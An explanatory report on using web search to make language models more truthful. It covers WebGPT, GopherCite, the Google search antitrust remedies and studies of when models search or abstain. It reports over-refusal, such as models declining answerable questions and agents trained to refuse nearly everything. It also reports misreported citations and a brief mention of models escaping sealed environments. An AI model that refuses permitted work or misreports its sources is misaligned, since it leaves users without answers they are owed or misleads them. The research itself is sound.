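When the model quoted a passage, the program stored it with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its references. If it had saved at least one reference, the model then received the question and the references and wrote its answer. The last command in the table let it decline a faulty or contentious question, but no command let it report that the evidence was too weak.

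### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-64

GPT-3 couldn't use this browser's commands without training. The team therefore built a graphical version for people, who used it to answer about 6,000 questions. Most of the questions (92%) came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the commands people used and the answers they wrote.

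This is behaviour cloning, which can teach a model to imitate knowledge it lacks, but retrieval removes much of that risk. WebGPT's demonstrators wrote their answers from passages that also appeared in the model's input, so the model could learn to report what those passages contained.

The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each, a person saw two of the models' answers to the same question, with their references, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each answer a score *r*:

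$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88%.

The best version of WebGPT, with 175 billion parameters, generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. For a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining this training with the 64-answer method added little. One likely reason is that the web is unpredictable. A model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites, and the reward model can then evaluate what each attempt found.

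Answering one question this way could take 6,400 browsing actions, because each of the 64 attempts could use up to 100. More demonstrations would have helped only gradually. Doubling their number raised the average score by about 0.13, so by the formula above, the new model would win about 53% of comparisons with the earlier one.

### What WebGPT achieved

People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons used in training were essential, since one wouldn't expect a model that only imitates people to beat them. People also preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the researchers removed WebGPT's references to make the two look more alike.

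People can prefer answers that are false, so the team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The 21% that were true but uninformative included a few that a processing mistake had left blank. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people.

The comparison with GPT-3 shows how retrieval differs from abstention. Under one set of instructions, the largest GPT-3 model replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which the test counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always gave an answer and still made fewer false statements. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT replied that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3 either predicted seven years of bad luck or declined to comment, depending on its instructions.

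Search could replace a harmless refusal with a false answer that had a citation. When asked about dreaming and making a wish, GPT-3 declined to comment, while WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites on TruthfulQA, perhaps because most of its training questions were of a different kind.

Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of falsehood. A model produces imitative falsehoods, such as popular superstitions, because they are common in its training text. Other falsehoods, including most hallucinations, occur because the model failed to learn what training was meant to teach. The TruthfulQA results suggest that WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods, which Nakano's team attributes to Bing's filtering and to the team's instructions to prefer trustworthy sources.

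The evidence on hallucination is less direct. The team didn't test for it because the people comparing answers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Those people rated WebGPT's factual accuracy about as highly as that of the human demonstrators, and its remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources rather than wild inventions.

### Why references made the answers easier to grade

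References help with Schulman's worry about raters who can't check every claim in a long answer. Judging whether a claim about medieval tax law is true takes expertise or hours of research, but a rater can judge whether a quoted passage supports it just by reading the passage. It is also easier to write clear instructions for checking support, so different raters agree more often and the team needs fewer ratings. Readers can use the same references to check an answer themselves.

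Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way has an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Schulman's problem then recurs in the choice of sources. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed. They suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

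Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may trust it too much. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its false statements may have been more likely to mislead. Its training did not reward it for conveying how sure it was, so it was a step towards truthfulness more than towards honesty.

### LaMDA and GopherCite

Google's *LaMDA* (2022) tested whether making a chatbot larger would make it more reliable. Larger models improved on every measure, but they remained far behind people on safety and on groundedness, which the paper defines as the extent to which a reply contains claims that someone can check against a known source. Access to outside tools could significantly improve groundedness.

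The survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) describes how LaMDA used a calculator, a translator and a retrieval system. For the query "How old is Rafael Nadal?", the retrieval system could return "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". One version of the model wrote a draft reply. A version with further training then sent its next message either to the tools or to the user, and it could keep querying the tools until it had enough information to reply. The calculator and translator show how naturally a system built for checkable facts becomes one that uses tools in general.

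DeepMind built GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), mainly to help people verify a language model's answers. Its developers argued that people can trust such answers only after checking them independently. GopherCite wrote its quotations in a special format so that a program could confirm that each one matched the source word for word. People then judged whether the quotation supported the answer.

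A reward model trained on those judgments ranked candidate answers and provided the reward for reinforcement learning. It also let GopherCite abstain when confidence in an answer was low. Because it combined retrieval with abstention, GopherCite came closest of these early systems to the goals of honesty training, although its confidence came from a judgment about evidence rather than the model's estimate of its own knowledge. An answer supported by a genuine quotation can still be wrong, because the source itself may be wrong.

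### What it takes to answer from the web

Much of the public evidence about AI companies' search systems comes from an antitrust case. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. At a second trial in 2025 to decide remedies, executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and the AI search company Perplexity testified about how their chatbots find information.

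In the resulting opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes what the industry calls grounding. A chatbot turns the user's request into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and uses the results to write a reply. The court found that this reduces hallucinations and gives a model information about recent events.

The search engine needs an index, a searchable record of web pages. To build one, a company runs crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy their contents, and then makes the copies searchable. Crawling has to continue because pages change. One Google document from the trial describes a store of pages that its crawler had visited within the previous few months. According to the document, this store is much larger than Common Crawl, a public collection with just over 3 billion pages in its latest release. Google's search index appears to be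 at least ten times the size of its closest rival's, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre.

The engine must also rank the pages, which matters even more for a chatbot than for a person. A person can skip a dubious site, but a Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers. WebGPT's claim about wishes is an example.

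Good ranking can conflict with speed. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than its ordinary search engine. FastSearch is faster, but a court found its results to be lower in quality.

Many AI companies have rented access to a search index instead of building one. Bing, an obvious choice, has only about 4% of the search market, and people in the field consider it less accurate than Google, especially for uncommon queries, according to Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason to cheer* (2025). This weakness matters because models are also most likely to get uncommon facts wrong from memory. Many AI companies have therefore bought results from SerpApi, a Texas company that runs Google searches and sells copies of the results. In September 2025, it listed Perplexity and Meta as customers, and it had previously listed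 OpenAI and Apple.

Google agreed to provide search results for grounding Meta's models but turned down OpenAI. Other companies can ground their models through Google's cloud service, but they get only information from the results, not the ranked results. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had problems with the quality of outside search providers, which led it to start building its own index.

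A developer also needs a model that can use the results. WebGPT started each step with a fresh summary and strictly limited the length of its references. In 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue described a chatbot that reads all of the first ten results before it answers, which requires a model that accepts much longer inputs.

Training such a model requires an environment where it can practise searching, and each session takes time and computation. During reinforcement learning, WebGPT partly offset this by having the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each browsing session, which made training about twice as efficient.

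Finally, someone or something has to grade the citations. A simple program can check that a quotation is genuine, as in GopherCite, but judging whether it supports a claim takes people or a model trained on their judgments. Improving such a model takes many more judgments. Doubling the number of comparisons made WebGPT's reward model only about 1.8% more accurate.

### The dispute over access to Google's index

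Mehta declined to break up Google but ordered it to share some of its data and search results with competitors. His *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued with the final judgment that December, explains why AI companies are eligible. Chatbots that use search meet many of the same needs as a search engine, and he wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance to them. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising. It must also requalify every year, which Mehta expected to be easy for OpenAI.

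The judgment requires Google to license its search results to competitors for five years, as Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies In United States v. Google* (2025) summarises, and to give them some data about its index and users. In trial slides from the US Department of Justice, Turley said the search results would be useful immediately, while the data would help OpenAI build its own index. He thought it would take five years to know whether OpenAI could build one.

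Both have limits. According to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, a competitor can use Google's results for no more than 40% of its queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that. Competitors get the index data only once, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that it comes without Google's measures of which pages are popular or reliable. The data also doesn't include the pages themselves. Tech Policy Press' *US Courts Remedies Not Enough* points out that the court acknowledged competitors will still have to crawl the web and process what they find. The same article notes that OpenAI built ChatGPT without any access to Google's index. ChatGPT's success shows that people will use a chatbot built this way, but not that its answers are as accurate as they would be with better search.

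The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share anything. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that the court's technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms and privacy safeguards. Google has appealed the whole ruling and argues that AI companies in particular should receive nothing because they are already extremely successful. Mehta refused to pause the order during the appeal because any sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

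By autumn, the parties were arguing over how to carry out the order. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 16 November that the technical committee considered it feasible to give AI companies Google's results while blocking their use for grounding. A company could then presumably show Google's links to its users but not give the results to the model that writes the answer, which would remove most of the benefit for accuracy. The appeal court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

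The European Commission went further in one respect in July 2026, when it specified which data about searches, clicks and rankings Google must share and included AI services that offer web search among the recipients. Google has appealed against this too, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) by the law firm Macfarlanes.

### The publishers behind the answers

An index is useful only if other people keep writing pages and let crawlers read them. Many publishers allow this because search engines send them readers. An AI answer can satisfy readers without a visit, so publishers may get fewer of them. Some evidence at the remedies trial indicated that people click on fewer ordinary results when Google shows an AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of its results page. But a Google document stated that a page linked from an Overview gets more clicks than it would as an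 ordinary result.

Google has considered letting publishers keep their pages out of AI grounding without disappearing from search. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that internal documents described this as a "hard red line". The US government asked the court to give publishers more choice over how Google uses their content, but Judge Mehta refused because the request was unrelated to the conduct he had found illegal.

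Publishers have had mixed results since then. World IP Review reported in June 2026 that Google must let publishers opt out of AI-driven search results (*Google must give publishers opt-out choice from AI-driven search results*). But Penske, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, lost a US lawsuit over AI Overviews because it did not show that Google had formally agreed to provide traffic in exchange for its articles (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*).

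These disputes affect accuracy as well as money. If a newspaper blocks a company's crawler, the company's chatbot may have to rely on a poorer account of the same event. When many good sources block crawlers, even an excellent ranking system has fewer good pages to rank.

### What users wanted anyway

A model can be honest without a search engine, but it may not be useful to someone who wants recent news. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gives the example of a model whose training data ends in October 2024, so it can't know about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. The model could honestly reply that its information is too old. Retraining it would take weeks or months, so only search can give the user an up-to-date answer.

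Companies also want search for purposes unrelated to honesty. Turley testified that OpenAI hopes to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that could, for example, find and buy a pair of shoes. He considered search necessary for that plan. Google has commercial reasons too. It told the court that searches in the United States rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews. Companies would probably have connected chatbots to the web even without research on hallucination.

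The pursuit of honesty affects how these systems are designed more than whether they are built. A shopping assistant needs current prices, but it doesn't need to quote the passage behind each claim or decline to answer when the evidence is weak. WebGPT and GopherCite had to collect evidence because their developers wanted people to check the answers. These features cost far less than a web index, but they are easier to neglect because a chatbot can seem just as helpful without them.

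Commercial products show sources, but companies decide how prominent to make them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reported that Google had moved the links in AI Overviews further down. By November, only about 50% of Overviews had a link within the first third of the text, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. The change makes readers less likely to see a source before they stop reading, though it doesn't make the answers less accurate.

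## Does a model with search still need to know what it knows?

A chatbot with a search tool still needs self-knowledge, because it has to decide which questions need a search. Searches can also fail, and if the model can't tell whether the documents it found answer the question, it may make a false statement, just as a model without search may guess when it doesn't remember something.

### What a wrong decision to search costs

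Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −1, and a search costs 0.1 for the time and money it takes. If the model's chance of being right is *p* from memory and *s* after a search, the expected scores are

$$\text{answer from memory: } 2p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{search first: } 2s - 1 - 0.1$$

Searching pays when it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points.

| Question | Right from memory | Right after a search | Score from memory | Score after a search |
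|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 60% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Familiar | 97% | 97% | 0.94 | 0.84 |

A model that mistakes the obscure question for a familiar one loses 0.5 by not searching, while one that searches unnecessarily on a familiar question loses only 0.1. A model that can't tell the two apart should therefore search every time if more than one question in six is obscure. If half are obscure, a model that always searches averages 0.77, while one that searches only on the obscure questions averages 0.82. This use of self-knowledge is much less valuable when search is reliable and carries only a small penalty.

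The gap widens if searching can reduce accuracy. If poor documents lower the model's accuracy on familiar questions from 97% to 90%, a needless search lowers its score by 0.24 instead of 0.1, and the model that always searches averages only 0.70.

In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when the model saw a relevant article. The same estimate could therefore in principle guide both the decision to search and the decision to trust the results.

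### Learning when to search

An early approach to deciding when to retrieve documents was based on the subject of the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts, with a measure of each subject's popularity. It also studied whether a system could decide for each question whether to retrieve documents, and found that this worked. Researchers have since developed many such methods because retrieval helps most with rarely mentioned and fast-changing facts.

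But a subject's popularity is the same for every model, so a rule based on it can't account for one model's unusual gaps or knowledge.

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, instead trained models to search according to what they knew. Their reward multiplies two numbers:

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \times r_{\text{search}}$$

The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second falls as the model makes more unnecessary searches. In the strictest version, the model tries each question several times, and if any attempt succeeds without searching, every attempt that searched scores zero. Like KARL, the method doesn't need labels made in advance to show which questions the model can answer from its own knowledge.

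The team first gave the model practice at both options by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples per question set, each with a randomly chosen target of zero, one or two searches. These examples taught the model how to search but not when. Without them, the strict penalty made the model stop searching altogether on HotpotQA.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. It searched an old copy of Wikipedia.

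| Training | Natural Questions: right | Searches per question | HotpotQA: right | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 |
| Searches free of charge | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 |
| MASH, strict penalty | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 |

On Natural Questions, the MASH model answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57% of those right. It therefore answered 21% of all the questions correctly from memory, about four-fifths as many as the model trained without a search tool did. It had evidently learned to identify most of the questions it could answer.

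Gul and colleagues then took the search tool away and counted any request to search as "I don't know". On Natural Questions, the MASH model requested a search on 85% of the questions it had always got wrong before training, and on 19% of those it had always got right. A comparison model trained on preference pairs, which do require labels, abstained on 85% and 13% respectively. On HotpotQA, the MASH model was clearly more cautious, requesting a search on 31% of the questions it had always got right, compared with 12% for the other model. With the tool switched on, this over-caution leads to an unneeded search rather than a missing answer.

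Another experiment suggests that better help can leave a model with less self-knowledge. When the team replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer, every model soon asked for help on every question, even under the strict penalty. Asking for help was an easy strategy to discover, and it was nearly always worthwhile early in training, when the models could answer few questions alone. With ordinary search, the models had a reason to try their own memory because the search was flawed.

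### Do models search at the right times?

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models with their own companies' search tools. Half of the 400 questions were general knowledge, and half came from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each question had four possible answers plus "not enough information".

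GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information". It seemed to detect that it lacked the answer but didn't use the search tool that would have supplied it. The researchers couldn't tell reliably when the other two models, from Anthropic and Google, had searched.

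The comparison isn't entirely fair to Mistral Small, because it was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini didn't receive this instruction because of a software error.

Some of the models' good decisions about searching depended on how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, giving credit when a model searched and then answered correctly and a penalty when it failed to search. The two best models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a clue and about 0.57 on those without one.

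Recent news is also an easy case, because a model only needs to know when its training data ends to recognise it. Obscure facts from before that date are harder. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of a real item, which is enough to prompt a guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers. A model that decides whether to search by how familiar a subject seems will therefore tend to skip the search when it has only partial knowledge.

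### Weighing the cost of help

Even a model that knows its chance of being right must compare it with the benefits and drawbacks of getting help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using an expert instead of a search engine. Seven open models could answer each multiple-choice question themselves or accept the expert's answer. The researchers told the models how accurate the expert was and how many points they would lose for consulting it. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

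At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, models always scored higher by answering themselves, because even a wrong answer scored 0 and a right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced consultations by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the models it increased them by 12 to 14 percentage points. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked for help more than half the time at the highest penalty.

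The models had some relevant self-knowledge, since all seven asked for help more often when their confidence was low, but they had trouble using it to make sensible choices. In a separate test with plain numbers, they could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers. They picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time when they had to work out the expected scores themselves, and 83% to 99.7% of the time when both scores were supplied.

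An outside program can do this arithmetic. You et al. had eight models answer trivia questions and used a simple rule to choose between each model's answer and that of a larger expert model, Qwen3-32B. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. But a version that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well. The models' stated confidence predicted their accuracy on individual questions too poorly to improve the decision.

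This weakens the case that a search system needs self-knowledge. Accurate reports from a model about which questions it can answer would be valuable, but a developer with an ordinary small model may do just as well with a fixed search policy. MASH's results are more encouraging, perhaps because training tied the model's decision to search directly to its successes and failures.

### When the documents don't settle the question

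After a search, the model has to judge whether it now has the answer. Suppose searches find the answer to 80% of the questions, and the model is wrong whenever they fail. With the scoring above, a model that always answers averages 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it recognises the failed searches and abstains, scoring 0 for abstaining, it averages 0.7. On harder questions, where only half the searches succeed, the averages are −0.1 and 0.4. A smaller penalty for searching wouldn't close this gap, because the gap comes from wrong answers.

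Documents can make abstention less likely even when they don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved documents held enough information to answer them. Models abstained less often with documents than without, and when the information was insufficient, every model often hallucinated where it should have abstained. The models also answered a good share of these questions correctly, so a rule against answering without sufficient documents would stop them from using what they know. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT but answered fewer questions correctly.

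The problem persisted in later tests. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models nearly 1,200 questions. Half had answers, and the others were about unknown future events, relied on false premises or left out necessary details. Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer from about 54% to 48%.

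That average makes the harm look more widespread than it was, because one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for much of the fall. Its abstentions dropped by more than half, while the other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. Kimi-K2 declined slightly more questions with search than without. When the team let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, but its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse.

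Part of the explanation is that people mostly write web pages about what they know, and rarely write that nobody knows the answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when given only the first kind, and 89% to 99% of the time when given only the second. Yet only 13% to 22% of the documents the models found indicated that a question had no answer. A model may then treat the lack of an answer as a reason to search again.

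Including examples of proper abstention in the prompt raised the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Adding documents about unanswerability to the collection helped by only 3.6 points, possibly because they ranked too low in the search results to reach the models.

Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. In *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, three open models did worse with a fixed set of five retrieved documents than with none. When those documents didn't contain the answer, the Qwen models tended to treat the information as unavailable and decline questions they could have tried to answer from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

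*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported claims. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient, but it also declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 12.0% for Qwen3-235B.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Suppose a model remembers that Wout Weghorst scored against Argentina, and a web page says that it was Virgil van Dijk. Let *p* be the chance that the model's memory is right and *r* the chance that a page of this kind is right. If the scorer must be one of the two and the errors are independent, the chance that it was Weghorst is

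$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

If *r* is 80% and the model's memory is 95% reliable, Weghorst has an 83% chance of being the right answer, and the model should keep it. If the memory is only 60% reliable, the chance falls to 27%, and the model should accept the correction. In general, the model should trust its memory over the page only if *p* is greater than *r*. A model that can't tell its reliable memories from its unreliable ones will either believe false pages or reject true ones.

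Telling a model to abstain when the documents look wrong is not enough, at least for small models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models were supposed to notice and abstain, but instructions in the prompt did not reliably get them to. Two of the five methods tested also asked the question without any documents, to use the model's memory as a check, but the accuracy of that memory limits how well the check can work.

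Whether a model abstains also depends on things unrelated to the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a conversation presented an earlier answer. When the retrieved evidence was neutral, an earlier confident reply in the assistant's own voice made Google's Gemma abstain 32 percentage points less often than with no earlier answer. An insistent user made gpt-oss abstain 41 points more often. This may be partly because the user asked it to confirm a claim, and a model that can't confirm a claim may say so. Gemma's result is more worrying, because a model that treats its own earlier confidence as evidence can't use search to correct itself.

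### Training search agents to abstain

A search agent is a model that can search repeatedly, read the results and choose its next step. Developers usually train it with a reward for right answers only, so it has no reason to admit that a search has failed. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for abstaining that depends on the question:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer} \\ 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma} - P & \text{abstention} \end{cases}$$

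Here *p* is the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the agent, trained without abstention, answered the question correctly. The agent could search during these attempts, so *p* measures what it can find out as well as what it remembers. The "courage" factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the agent to answer.

The table shows the calculated reward for abstaining when *P* is zero.

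| Earlier success rate, *p* | Reward for abstaining, *γ* = 1 | Reward for abstaining, *γ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An answer's expected reward is its chance of being right. If that chance is still *p*, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when *p* is above 50% for *γ* = 1, or above about 25% for *γ* = 0.2. The lower *γ* offsets an incentive to refuse that ordinary question answering lacks, because refusing at once is much easier than carrying out several searches.

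The last term, *P*, keeps the agent from refusing too often or too rarely. The method calculates an expected refusal rate for each batch of questions from the values of *p* and compares it with the actual rate. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 40% of the questions. With *γ* at 0.2, the reward for refusing a question with a 50% success rate falls from 0.13 to −0.15, below the reward for a wrong answer. If the agent refuses everything, the reward for refusing drops to −1. If it refuses too rarely, the reward for refusing rises.

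Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia, starting with 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model. The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
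| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Depends on the question, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Depends on the question, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

In the first row, the agent had a search tool and training in how to use it, but it still answered more than four in ten questions incorrectly and almost never abstained.

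With *γ* at 0.2, the new reward cut wrong answers by more than a third and lowered right answers by only 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced about as many errors but 4 points fewer right answers. The advantage shrinks at more cautious settings. If each error cancels one right answer, the new reward with *γ* at 0.2 scores 25.0 points per 100 questions, less than the 27.6 for a fixed reward of 0.4. Raising *γ* to 1 brings the score to 29.9, but a fixed reward of 0.6 scores almost the same. The method therefore mainly helps developers who want fewer errors without many more refusals.

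The new reward also made training much more stable. When the team skipped the worked examples, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to refuse 99.9% of the questions, the same collapse that researchers have seen in models without search. With the new reward and *γ* at 0.2, the agent refused 24.6%.

The evidence comes from one fairly small model. The method also estimates *p* only once, so its estimates can become outdated, just as fixed labels can. The batch adjustment corrects only the overall number of refusals.

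### What search improves in practice

Search helps most on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA scores of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. GPT-5 got 49% right from memory alone in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so the test can measure little further progress with search.

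HalluHard, by contrast, tests longer answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, except in the programming tasks. An automated judge then finds each cited source, reads its full text where possible and checks whether it supports the claim. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two annotators.

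The table gives the share of claims that failed this check. For programming, it gives the share of replies with at least one invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
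| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

Fan and colleagues call all these failures hallucinations, but a failed claim may be true and just cite a source that doesn't support it. The rates without search are especially high because the models had to cite sources from memory. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, which may do better.

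For the research questions, the study separates incorrect citations, such as those to nonexistent sources, from claims that the cited source didn't support. A claim can have both problems.

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

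Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references, but it did much less to make sure the sources supported the claims. One reason is that many research papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model might see only a paper's title and summary, then describe details it hadn't seen. An honest model would have limited its claims to what it had read.

The remaining errors are harder for a reader to catch. A reader can spot an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to notice that the model misreported it. With search, 29.6% of Claude's research claims failed, and wrong references account for at most 7.0 percentage points of that. More than three-quarters of the failures therefore cited a real source correctly but misreported its content. For GPT-5.2, the share was nearly nine in ten.

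## Has honesty research advanced general capabilities?

A model that can send queries, read pages and decide what to do next can use the same skills to shop, write software or probe a computer network. Research that began partly to reduce false statements may therefore have made models more capable in general. Many AI safety researchers would consider this a drawback, because they fear that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control the models.

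### Why a WebGPT developer wanted truthful models

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's four lead developers, gave a long-term reason for the project in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). Aligned AGI is artificial general intelligence that could do most of the intellectual work people do and would reliably pursue the goals people intended. Hilton wanted to practise on a smaller problem with a similar structure. A truthful language model has to compete with the other models of its day and fail very rarely. It also needs better supervision than simple human approval, since people may approve of false answers they can't check.

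Hilton's target was a text-only assistant that would express doubt about claims that might be false. In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims it didn't hedge would be free of negligent falsehoods, and nine in ten AI researchers would fail to elicit such a falsehood within ten exchanges. Hilton thought future pretrained models could reach this standard with WebGPT's methods, some form of debate between models, and training on questions designed to make them err.

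### Three objections

This kind of research looks a lot like product development, so companies might do it anyway. Hilton replied that a team interested only in capabilities would have paid much less attention to human feedback, and that few people outside alignment research were likely to work on negligent falsehoods. One commenter argued that machine learning researchers were already making models more reliable on familiar kinds of input, and wanted alignment work to focus on unfamiliar ones.

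Hilton's reply looks weaker in 2026, because human feedback is now a standard part of chatbot training and Artificial Analysis, a commercial company, has built a test that penalises confident errors. But commercial developers may have taken an interest because alignment researchers did this work first, so they might not have done it on their own.

A second objection is that truthful models are worth more money and so attract investment in larger ones. Hilton didn't consider this a major concern but advised particular care over what to publish and release. The effect is hard to measure because customers pay for more than reliability.

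The third objection is that models like WebGPT make it normal for AI systems to act on the outside world. Hilton answered that more capable models need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make anyone safer, and those would make research much more expensive. Hilton added that early experiments reveal risks while the stakes are low. Hilton conceded that there might be a period when models could do serious damage but couldn't yet escape from a sealed environment, and that early precedents could make this period more dangerous, but was not persuaded by that argument. Hilton did see a clear line at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Buying shoes for people, as OpenAI hopes its assistant will do, is such a task.

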